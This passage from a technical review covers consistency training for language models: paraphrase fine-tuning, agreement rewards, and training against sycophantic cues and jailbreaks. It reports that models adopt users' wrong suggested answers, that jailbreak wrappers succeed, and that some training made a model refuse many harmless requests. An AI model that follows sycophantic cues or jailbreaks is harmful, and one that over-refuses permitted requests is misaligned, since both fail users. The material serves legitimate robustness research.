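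With three runs per prompt, this takes 9,000 replies per model for the questions and their paraphrases, plus 2,700 for the messages, their corrected copies and a version with random typos. Writing 600 paraphrases by hand would take only three working days at the speed Gardner and colleagues reported for contrast sets.

Small effects would still be hard to detect. Suppose 10% of a model's answers differ between two generators' paraphrases. With 300 questions in the reported half and a single run, the difference between the model's two scores has a standard error of √(0.1 / 300), or about 1.8 points. The own-style bonus b is half the difference between two such differences, so its standard error is about 1.3 points and its margin of error about 2.5 points. Repeated runs would reduce the margin somewhat, but detecting a bonus of 1 point, as in the invented example, would take several thousand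 questions.

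## Training on synthetic variants to make answers more consistent

Developers can also use variants as training data, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. They can train the model to give the gold answer to every variant, penalise it when its answers to two variants differ, or reward it for giving consistent answers across a group of paraphrases. All three methods can raise a consistency score without making the model much more consistent for real users.

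### The same gold answer for every variant

The simplest objective treats each variant as a separate training example. Write x₁ to x_K for the variants of a question, y for the gold answer, and p for the probability that the model assigns. Training lowers the loss

L = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(y | xₖ).

Suppose the model gives "180 km" a probability of 0.9 after the original train question and 0.3 after the version with a typo. The two terms are −log 0.9 = 0.11 and −log 0.3 = 1.20, so training mostly changes how the model handles the typo.

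This loss doesn't compare the model's answers with each other. It also falls when the model learns missing facts or picks up the short, uniform style of the gold answers, and both changes make its answers agree more often. To find out what the variants contribute, researchers need to compare the model with a second one trained only on the original questions. Training on invalid variants does lasting damage because each one teaches the model to give a wrong answer.

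Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built such training data by guided prompting in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. GPT-4 rewrites a question in ways such as using synonyms or changing the sentence structure. It answers each rewrite and shortens each answer to one or two words. It then answers each rewrite again by choosing from a list of these short answers plus the original correct one. Choosing from a shared list makes agreement much easier. GPT-4's score on a measure of whether one answer implies another rose from 48.2 to 90.0 out of 100.

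The team then fine-tuned two smaller models on 90% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and tested them on the rest. They used both full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the same consistency measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
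| None | 0.218 | 0.216 |
| LoRA, without guided data | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| LoRA, with guided data | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| Full, without guided data | 0.388 | 0.501 |
| Full, with guided data | 0.421 | 0.531 |

Raj and colleagues report that their models became more than twice as consistent, which is true of Llama 3 with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning without the guided data raised that model's consistency score from 0.216 to 0.501. With full fine-tuning, the guided data account for about a tenth of Llama 3's total gain and about a sixth of Llama 2's. With LoRA, they account for most of the gain, but that gain is small.

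People also labelled Llama 2's answers as right or wrong. The share of answer pairs in which both answers were right rose from 32.6% without training to 34.7% with LoRA and guided data. With only about 82 test questions, chance could easily produce a difference of two percentage points.

Full fine-tuning still improved consistency on three datasets that the models had not trained on, while LoRA made Llama 2 slightly less consistent and Llama 3 slightly more consistent. But full fine-tuning harmed other abilities more than LoRA did, and scores on GSM8K maths problems fell noticeably. Raj and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA.

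### Teaching a model to check its own paraphrase

Choi built a consistency check into the training examples. Each example contains two wordings of a question. Before answering, the model must restate the question, write its own paraphrase, and verify that it would choose the same option. The training set contains 7,192 of the RoParQ questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent.

Choi's measure, XParaCon, starts from sᵢ, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings of question i:

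XParaCon = −log₂( (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ ).

A rise of 1 means the average spread halved. The choice of questions may inflate Llama's gain, for reasons given in the previous section, which also lists the spreads before and after training. Accuracy changed as follows, in percent.

| Model | General knowledge, before | After | Maths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
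| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 34.4 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 | 82.1 | 94.2 | 95.1 |

Llama became more consistent in maths but lost 5.3 points of accuracy. XParaCon alone doesn't show whether that is an improvement, because a question that the model gets wrong in every wording has a spread of zero and counts as perfectly consistent. Mistral solved more maths problems after training, but its XParaCon score fell slightly, perhaps because it now solved some problems in one wording and not in another.

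The evidence is mixed for Choi's conclusion that training brought small models close to much larger ones. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.63 on general knowledge, still well below the untrained 70B model's 3.22. Qwen3-4B overtook several larger models in maths, but it already scored higher than the 30B model in the same family before training. Choi compares the trained models only with untrained ones, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the paraphrase check and how much from practice on similar questions.

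### Code models and a misleading measure

In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning on perturbed instructions with ordinary fine-tuning. They started with about 30,000 programming instructions with solutions and perturbed the instructions in nine ways, including typos, synonyms, and translation into another language and back. They trained six versions of small code models on the unaltered data and on 32 perturbed datasets. The table shows the average percentage of HumanEval problems the models solved.

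| Training | Unaltered instructions | Perturbed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Unaltered data | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Perturbed data | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced 20.1 of the 20.6 points gained on perturbed instructions. The perturbed data added the remaining half point but lowered the score on unaltered instructions by one point.

The paper nevertheless describes a clear gain in robustness, because it relies mainly on relative degradation:

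RD = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score.

RD can improve because a model's score on unaltered instructions falls. After ordinary fine-tuning, StarCoderBase-1B solved 21.3% of problems with unaltered instructions and 17.9% with perturbed ones, an RD of 16.0%. After training on perturbed data, it solved fewer of both, 20.2% and 17.7%, but its RD improved to 12.4%. Only the two versions of CodeLlama-7B clearly improved on perturbed instructions, by 3.9 and 1.7 points, while DeepSeek-Coder's score fell by 2.8 points.

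For StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues also tested each kind of training on types of perturbation not included in that training. The columns show the percentage of problems solved.

| Training data | No edits | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
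| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Training on character edits helped the model with character edits but made it worse at everything else, and training on word edits didn't help with word edits. Training on the mixture was the safest choice. It beat ordinary training on each of the three kinds of edit, though by less than half a point on word and sentence edits, and did slightly worse on the test that combined all three (17.7% against 17.9%). These results come from one small model on 161 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the table shows no sign that training on one kind of noise makes a model more tolerant of noise in general.

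Some of the variants may also be invalid. In a printed example, the original instruction is to check whether a list contains two numbers closer together than a threshold. The altered instruction is to check that "any two numbers are closer together than the given threshold", which could mean every pair. The worked examples below the instruction show which meaning is intended, but a model trained on many such pairs of instructions may learn to rely less on the instruction.

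### A penalty for disagreement

The second objective compares the model's outputs directly. For an original x and a variant x′, it adds a penalty to the ordinary task loss:

L = L_task + λ · D( p(·|x), p(·|x′) ).

D measures how much the two probability distributions over answers differ, and is zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes disagreement.

A model can also bring D to zero by ignoring the question. Suppose that, on a question with two options, Model A gives the right option a probability of 0.95 in the original wording and 0.5 in a paraphrase. Its average task loss is 0.37. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, Model A's penalty is 0.49λ. Model B gives both options a probability of 0.5 whatever the question is, so its task loss is 0.69 and its penalty is zero. Model B has the lower total loss when λ exceeds 0.65. A model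 that is confident and right in both wordings would have a lower total loss than either, but training with a high λ can produce a model that gives uncertain answers to questions it finds hard.

When the output is a long text, a single overall comparison can miss a change in one important sentence. A summary of a medical article might stay the same except for the dose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, split each summary into segments and match the segments from the clean and the perturbed article. If dᵤ is the change in meaning of segment u, the penalty is

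(1/U) Σᵤ dᵤ + (1/β) log Σᵤ exp(β dᵤ).

The first part is the average change. When β is large, the second part depends mostly on the largest changes, so one badly altered sentence has a large effect even among many stable ones. Another term keeps the weights added by LoRA small.

The results were mixed. Li and colleagues compared their method with SMART, an earlier method that penalises disagreement over the whole output. On a measure of how much the summary's meaning changed (lower is better), the new method scored 0.196 against SMART's 0.182 on one set of news articles and 0.214 against 0.222 on another. With Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, it scored 0.553 against 0.488. It did much better than SMART when a model trained on news had to summarise biomedical articles, with a combined instability score of 0.194 against 0.333. The comparison doesn't include a model trained without a penalty,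 so it can't show how much either penalty helped.

The penalty may also miss differences that arise when the model writes its own summary. During training, the model reads the same reference summary after both versions of the article, and the penalty compares its internal states at each point. In use, the model continues from its own words, so an early difference can grow.

Robotics researchers have tried penalties too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task described in words. It adds the variance of the scores across checked paraphrases of the task description to the loss, and reports that both consistency and accuracy improved. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests robots that follow written instructions. With a strong penalty, the robot succeeded in 84.4% of trials with the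 standard instruction, 81.6% with paraphrases and 81.2% with held-out paraphrases. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, it did slightly better on paraphrases than on the standard instruction. With 250 trials each, the differences between standard and paraphrased instructions are not distinguishable from zero at either penalty strength.

### A reward for agreement

The third objective uses reinforcement learning. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples a group of answers, gives each a reward r, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. It scores each answer by (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

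*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) adapts this to paraphrases. The system, Con-RAG, looks up documents before it answers. For each of n paraphrases, the model writes g answers. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to all the answers to the other paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = (1 / ((n−1)g)) Σ_{u≠i} Σₘ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ),

where oᵤₘ is answer m to paraphrase u. With six paraphrases and four answers each, a full calculation takes 480 comparisons per question. Con-RAG compares each answer with only three others, which cuts the number to 72. Similarity here means BLEU, a count of shared words and phrases.

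This reward does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Suppose the model answers the train question with "180 km" in 40% of samples and "20 km" in 60%, however the question is worded. Suppose also that similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Agreement reward | Accuracy reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 20 km | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With agreement alone, "20 km" earns more, so training makes the model consistently wrong. With the accuracy reward, "180 km" earns more. The full reward is

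r = α · agreement + γ · accuracy.

With equal weights, the right answer always scores highest if it is among the samples, because it always scores more than 1 and a wrong answer scores at most 1.

A model that answers every question with the same word gets the highest possible agreement reward, 1. The accuracy term discourages this when the model can do better, since a model that is always right earns 2. The term is less effective when the questions are very hard. A model with an agreement of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.2 earns 0.6, less than the 1 that a constant answer earns from agreement alone. If every sample is already the same wrong word, the accuracy term can't correct the model, because every reward is the same and GRPO has no better answer to reinforce.

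When there is no gold answer, Con-RAG penalizes the trained model for moving far from the original. The original model would rarely have given one constant answer, so the penalty discourages collapse, but it doesn't check whether the answers are true.

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) use a reward that is even easier to satisfy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on requests for job or investment advice that differ in a detail such as the user's gender. The reward compares the entropy of the replies, a measure of how much information they carry, instead of their content. A list of ten engineering jobs for men and a list of ten nursing jobs for women could have the same entropy. The paper reports less variability after training, but equal entropy is weak evidence that men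 and women get the same advice.

### What the group reward achieved

An experiment with Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, tested the two parts of Con-RAG's reward separately. An LLM judge labeled pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent.

| Reward | Exactly correct answers (%) | Consistent answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Agreement only | 51.5 | 79.0 |
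| Accuracy only | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 81.8 |

A reward based only on agreement, with no gold answer, raised accuracy by almost ten points. This makes sense if the model's most common answer is usually right, unlike in the "20 km" example. The paper suggests that invented answers tend to vary with the wording, so rewarding agreement filters many of them out. The same reward would reinforce a popular misconception, which a model may repeat in every wording.

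With Llama-3.1-8B, the combined reward raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 56% to 77% and consistency from 77.8% to 91.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data cut accuracy to 24%, a drop so large that the baseline may have been badly set up. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, ordinary fine-tuning came close to Con-RAG, with accuracy of 22% against 23% and consistency of 69.3% against 72.3%. Most of the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per dataset. If so, the 21-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be.

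The agreement reward also raised consistency on questions that need paragraph-length answers. On ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and accuracy, as graded by a language model, rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. An adapted version of Chain of Guidance lowered consistency on both sets, but the original method was designed for short answers, and a competing team adapted it.

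BLEU rewards shared words, so a model could score higher by using stock phrases. To test this, the researchers replaced BLEU with a measure of similar meaning. Shared wording fell, but the judge's consistency score hardly changed (60.1% against 59.3%), so stock phrases are probably not the main source of the gain.

Models were also tested across datasets to check whether they had learned to give safe, generic answers tied to one dataset. Training on Natural Questions raised consistency on ELI5 from 62.8% to 69.5% with no loss of accuracy. Training on ELI5 raised consistency on Natural Questions from 53.2% to 56.8%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. About two-thirds of the consistency gain carried over in each case.

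### Correcting the prompt instead of the model

It may be unnecessary to train the answering model to handle typos and other damaged text. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared several remedies on three classification tasks with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They used a search program to choose the edits to the instructions that reduced accuracy the most. The table shows the share of the model's accuracy lost to these edits.

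| Remedy | Replaced words | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Train the model to process clean and damaged instructions alike | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Ask the untrained model to correct the instruction | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Correct repeatedly with a model fine-tuned for the purpose | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Replace words to make the text more predictable | 18.2% | 11.0% |

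Asking the model to repair the instruction removed about four-fifths of the damage from character edits, more than any trained method did. The fine-tuned corrector was best at undoing replaced words, but it had an advantage because its 2,900 training pairs came partly from PromptBench, which also supplied the test instructions. It may have learned the kinds of word replacements used in these particular attacks.

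Correction requires an extra call to a model, though an application that reuses one instruction needs to correct it only once. Correction is also less suited to paraphrases, which have no error to repair. Agrawal and colleagues tested only instructions, so a corrector might still harm users' questions, for example by "fixing" an unusual name.

### One generator for training and testing

Every generator produces some rewordings more often than others. A language model may, for example, turn most questions that start with "How far" into ones that start with "What distance". A model trained on thousands of these examples will handle "What distance" well. If the same generator writes the test, the score rises, but a user who types "so how far'd the train get" may see no benefit.

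Suppose training raises agreement from 70% to 90% on the generator's paraphrases but only from 70% to 75% on paraphrases written by people. A test that uses the generator's paraphrases would show a gain of 20 points, while users would see a gain of 5. Testing on new questions doesn't fix this if the same generator paraphrases them, because it rewrites them in the same way as the training questions.

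A generator given the gold answer can also leave hints in its paraphrases. If the answer is Shakespeare, it may turn "Who wrote the play?" into "Which English playwright wrote it?" A model trained on these paraphrases can learn to rely on such hints, and test paraphrases from the same generator will contain more of them. Choi's two paraphrasers received the gold answers and wrote both the training and the test questions. Con-RAG's paraphraser, Llama-3.1-70B, also wrote both sets and received the answers to the short-answer questions.

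The Con-RAG team showed the answers to the model that wrote the paraphrases so that it would keep each question's meaning. Without the answer, the model turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background, which has a different answer. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, an untrained model answered 37.0% of the originals correctly, 36.4% of the paraphrases written with the answer in view, and 27.4% of those written without it. The team attributes the nine-point gap between the two kinds of paraphrase to changed meanings and saw no paraphrase that gave the answer away. Subtle hints could also explain part of the gap, and people would have to read the paraphrases to tell how much.

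The remedy takes little extra work because Choi already has paraphrases from both Gemini and Claude. A model could be trained on Gemini's and tested only on Claude's. Paraphrases written by people would be better still. In the table, a new generator is one whose variants appear only in the test.

| Study | New kinds of perturbation | New generator | New datasets | Separate score for answer-changing variants |
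|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | Adversarial questions, with no clear gain | No | Yes | No |
| Choi | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, in detail for one model | Only as part of the new kinds | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Con-RAG | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |

There is fairly good evidence that training carries over to new datasets, at least for Con-RAG. The evidence that it carries over to new kinds of perturbation is weak and partly negative, and none of these studies tested the same kind of paraphrase from a generator not used in training. The trained models in the table have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

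### Does the model still notice real changes?

All three objectives teach a model to keep its answer when the wording changes. A model can overgeneralize and keep its answer even when the question itself changes. The warning that Bakshi and colleagues added to their financial prompts had a similar effect.

Raj and colleagues' consistency scores cover only paraphrases of the same question, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become too insensitive to wording. They could have used questions from their larger training set to test for this. It includes 1,200 questions from AmbigQA, which contains near-identical questions with different answers. For example, one asks when *The Simpsons* first aired as a short on another programme (April 1987), and another asks when it first aired as a half-hour show (December 1989). A model that is too insensitive to wording might give the same date for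 both.

A test needs to measure both agreement across meaning-preserving variants and accuracy on answer-changing variants. If training raises agreement from 75% to 90% but lowers accuracy from 85% to 65%, the model has mostly learned to ignore changes in its input.

Developers can also train models on the variants used for testing. If a variant changes the answer to a problem, it needs its own correct answer. AdaR, for example, computes new answers when it changes the numbers. If training rewards a model for answering consistently across a group of variants, those with different correct answers must go in separate groups. Otherwise, the model will earn a reward for giving the same distance for trips of 3 hours and 4 hours at the same speed.

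## Training models to ignore misleading cues

If a user writes "I believe the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, a model will often answer B, even when it would have chosen C without the remark. Researchers call this tendency to adopt the user's view *sycophancy*. A program can add such a remark to any question, so training data is easy to produce. *Consistency training* pairs each altered prompt with the original and trains the model to respond to the altered prompt as it does to the original.

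| | Prompt | Untrained model's answer | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A train travels at 60 km per hour for 3 hours. How far does it go? (A) 20 km (B) 200 km (C) 180 km (D) 63 km | C | – |
| With cue | I believe the answer is B. (The same question and options follow.) | B | C |

Adding a cue leaves the question's wording intact, so it avoids the risk that a clumsy paraphrase or a typo will change the question's meaning. The difficulty is deciding whether the model should ignore the added sentence.

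### The model's own answer as the target

The target in the table is the model's own answer to the clean prompt, generated before training starts. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this avoids two problems with stored answers. Old answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, and training on answers from a weaker model may make a stronger one less capable.

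They tested the second problem on Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. After training on its own answers, it scored 89.1%. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the stored answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, and the two kinds of training produced MMLU scores within half a point of each other. Stale answers therefore seem to do serious damage only when a much weaker model wrote them.

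Consistency training can make a model copy its own faults. Suppose a model behaves badly on 5% of clean prompts and 40% of prompts with a cue. Perfect consistency training would lower the 40% to 5%. But if the model behaved badly on 60% of clean prompts, the same training would raise the 40% to 60%. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused when they were presented without a cue.

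### What each method matches

Five methods share this setup and differ in which part of the model's behaviour has to match.

| Method | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | The words of the answer |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The residual stream, the running record that the model keeps for each token |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How much each token draws on each earlier token |
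| MLP consistency training (MLPCT) | The activations inside each layer's MLP, the part that processes tokens one by one |
| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the cued answer |

BCT, which James Chua and colleagues devised, uses the loss for training on gold answers, with the model's clean answer y in place of the gold one:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt with cue, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

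ACT works on the model's internal state. Each layer reads the residual stream, a long list of numbers for each token, and adds to it. Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching these numbers would help at all. While Gemma 2 2B read a prompt with a cue, they overwrote its numbers with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally and 65% when they overwrote a single layer. ACT trains the model to produce the clean numbers without this help:

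L = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖hₗₜ(with cue) − hₗₜ(clean)‖².

The clean numbers come from a frozen copy of the starting model. The average covers only the run of final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions proved unstable. This run includes the whole question when the cue is at the start of the prompt, but leaves almost no tokens to match when the cue is at the end.

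Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added AttCT and MLPCT. A layer contains several attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in proportions that add up to 1. AttCT compares these proportions between the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. MLPCT compares the MLP's activations by the angle between them:

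L = 1 − cos(h with cue, h clean), averaged over layers and shared tokens.

Both methods adjust only the attention weights, so the model can satisfy MLPCT only by changing which information reaches the MLP.

RMCT, by Sohaib Imran and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. In the version that Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran, the model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. Let q be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and q₀ the share when it is absent. Each answer to the cued prompt earns

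r = −(q − q₀)(y − q),

where y is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model answers B 25% of the time on its own and 75% of the time with the cue. Then each B earns −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125, and every other answer earns +0.375. If the model overcorrects and says B only 10% of the time, the signs reverse and B earns +0.135.

This reward depends only on how often the model says B, so it doesn't prevent the model from giving the same answer to every question. A reward for agreement alone has the same problem. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma with RMCT at seven learning rates, and at five of them the trained model gave the same response to at least 95% of the validation questions.

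### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist wrong suggestions and, separately, to resist jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would refuse if asked plainly. The table shows percentages measured with the model's thinking mode off.

| Measure | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the suggested wrong answer | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |
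| Accuracy on MMLU without cues | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

BCT removed about a quarter of the sycophantic answers. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. There was more room for improvement on smaller models. Gemma 3 27B avoided the wrong suggestion 67.8% of the time before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT. Its accuracy also rose slightly with both methods.

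BCT was far stronger against jailbreaks, but the trained model also refused many harmless requests. The last two rows use harmless prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these figures suggest. The model refused too often because every target in the jailbreak data was a refusal, which made "refuse more often" fit the data almost as well as "ignore the wrapper". Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would fix this, but they didn't test it.

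### More methods and more kinds of behaviour

Gautam and colleagues tested four of the methods on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how much of the untrained models' bias towards the cue remained after training, where 1 means no improvement. On held-out questions, the figure was 0.019 for AttCT and 0.19 for MLPCT, and both did much better than BCT. Gupta and colleagues found in the evaluation code that the cues in the held-out questions used the same wordings as in training, so these results don't show that the models resist new kinds of cue.

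The team also tested whether training against one problem helps with others. One of these is "frustration", the distressed-sounding replies that Gemma models write after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. A language model scored frustration from 0 to 10. All results here are for Gemma 3 27B.

| Training | Bias towards cues | Jailbreaks that succeed | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
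| MLPCT on cues | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

A model that learned to stay calm and keep engaging also engaged with far more harmful requests, so consistency with a desirable clean response can be harmful where a different response is needed. In the jailbreak row, training on jailbreaks more than halved the bias towards cues but, oddly, did not reduce jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues used BCT on the same base model and cut ClearHarm jailbreaks from 76.4% to 11.0%, so the outcome must depend heavily on the details of the training data and setup.

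### Four methods on the same data

Each of these studies used its own data and tests. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a comparison of BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT that used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every training prompt began with a suggested answer, which was right for 239 questions and wrong for the rest.

The team wrote down its predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them. (Nobody outside the team can verify the timestamps, and the team wrote later predictions after seeing earlier results.)

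The table shows *harmful-cue following*, which is how often a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer, as a percentage of the questions it answers correctly on its own. The other cue types include an earlier answer planted in the conversation and misleading solved examples.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cue types | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cue types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
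| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

All four methods work on the cue used in training, but much less of the benefit carries over to other cues. RMCT looks best throughout, though part of its lead on Gemma comes from a new bias toward answering D, which makes the model seem to resist any hint that names another letter. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without any cue.

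As a control for BCT, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same clean answers without showing it a cue. On Gemma, this alone reduced harmful-cue following to 23.7%, about two-thirds of BCT's improvement, so most of BCT's apparent effect on that model came from training on its own answers rather than from learning to ignore the cue. On Llama, the control slightly increased harmful-cue following, to 59.2%.

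### Correct cues lose their influence too

Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tested correct ones. They took questions that the model got wrong on its own, both before and after training, and added a cue that named either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave the cued answer before and after training.

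| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that every method would weaken correct cues, and this held in every training run. They chose the side-by-side comparison in the table later, so it is exploratory, but the pattern is the same across four methods and two models.

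This result is unsurprising given the training data. Only 20% of the cues were right, slightly worse than a random pick among four options, so it was correct for the models to learn to ignore them. BCT also trained the models to reject some correct cues. In 144 of the 239 cases where the cue was right, Gemma's own clean answer disagreed with it, so Gemma was trained to repeat its mistake. The same happened in 114 cases for Llama.

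### The effect depends on where the cue stands

In training, the cue always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues then moved the cue to three other places and measured by what proportion each method reduced how often the model followed harmful cues. A negative number means the trained model followed them more often than the untrained one.

| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
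|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

ACT and AttCT give almost no protection when a user adds "I think it's B" after the options, which is a natural place for it. Cues near the end are originally stronger, but that isn't the main reason, because when Gupta and colleagues compared only cues of similar original strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect before the options and 17% after them. RMCT on Llama is the one clear exception to this weak protection after the options. The figures for RMCT on Gemma after the options come mostly from the model's preference for answering D, and a stricter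 count lowers them to 18% and 10%.

One possible reason is that each token can draw only on earlier tokens. A cue that comes first can affect how the model represents every word of the question, and training can weaken that effect at each word. When the cue comes last, the model has already processed the question and options, so training that changed how it reads them can do little to reduce the cue's effect.

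Varying the cue's position in training helps. In another version of BCT, Gupta and colleagues put each cue at one of the four positions at random, as Chua's original recipe does. For cues at the end of the prompt, this raised the share of influence removed from 18% to 93% on Gemma and from −21% to 55% on Llama. But on Llama, the share removed for cues at the front fell from 72% to 38%. Correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones on both models.

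### The heads that carry the cue remain in use

Earlier work by the same group had found a few attention heads that pass the cue on to the answer. Some read the cued letter, and others write it into the model's prediction. To check whether training had removed this mechanism, Gupta and colleagues took the questions on which a trained model still followed a wrong cue. They reset seven of these heads in Gemma, or three in Llama, to their values without the cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, similar to the result in the untrained models. Resetting randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

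The route therefore still works when a cue gets through. The test covers only the remaining failures, so it can't show how much of the cue's effect the heads carry on questions that training fixed. To find where training made the difference, the team copied blocks of attention layers from the trained models into the untrained ones. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced about half to three-quarters of the improvement, while copying the block after them reproduced at most 8%. Training seems to reduce what reaches the heads without changing the heads themselves.

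BCT and the methods that match internal states look much alike in how they affect the attention heads that carry cues and in how they treat correct cues. This complicates the view that BCT works differently. Irpan and colleagues inferred a difference because BCT moved the two prompts' internal states further apart, while ACT kept them close. Gautam and colleagues found that BCT changed internal states in a different direction from the other three methods. Both findings may be right despite the similarities.

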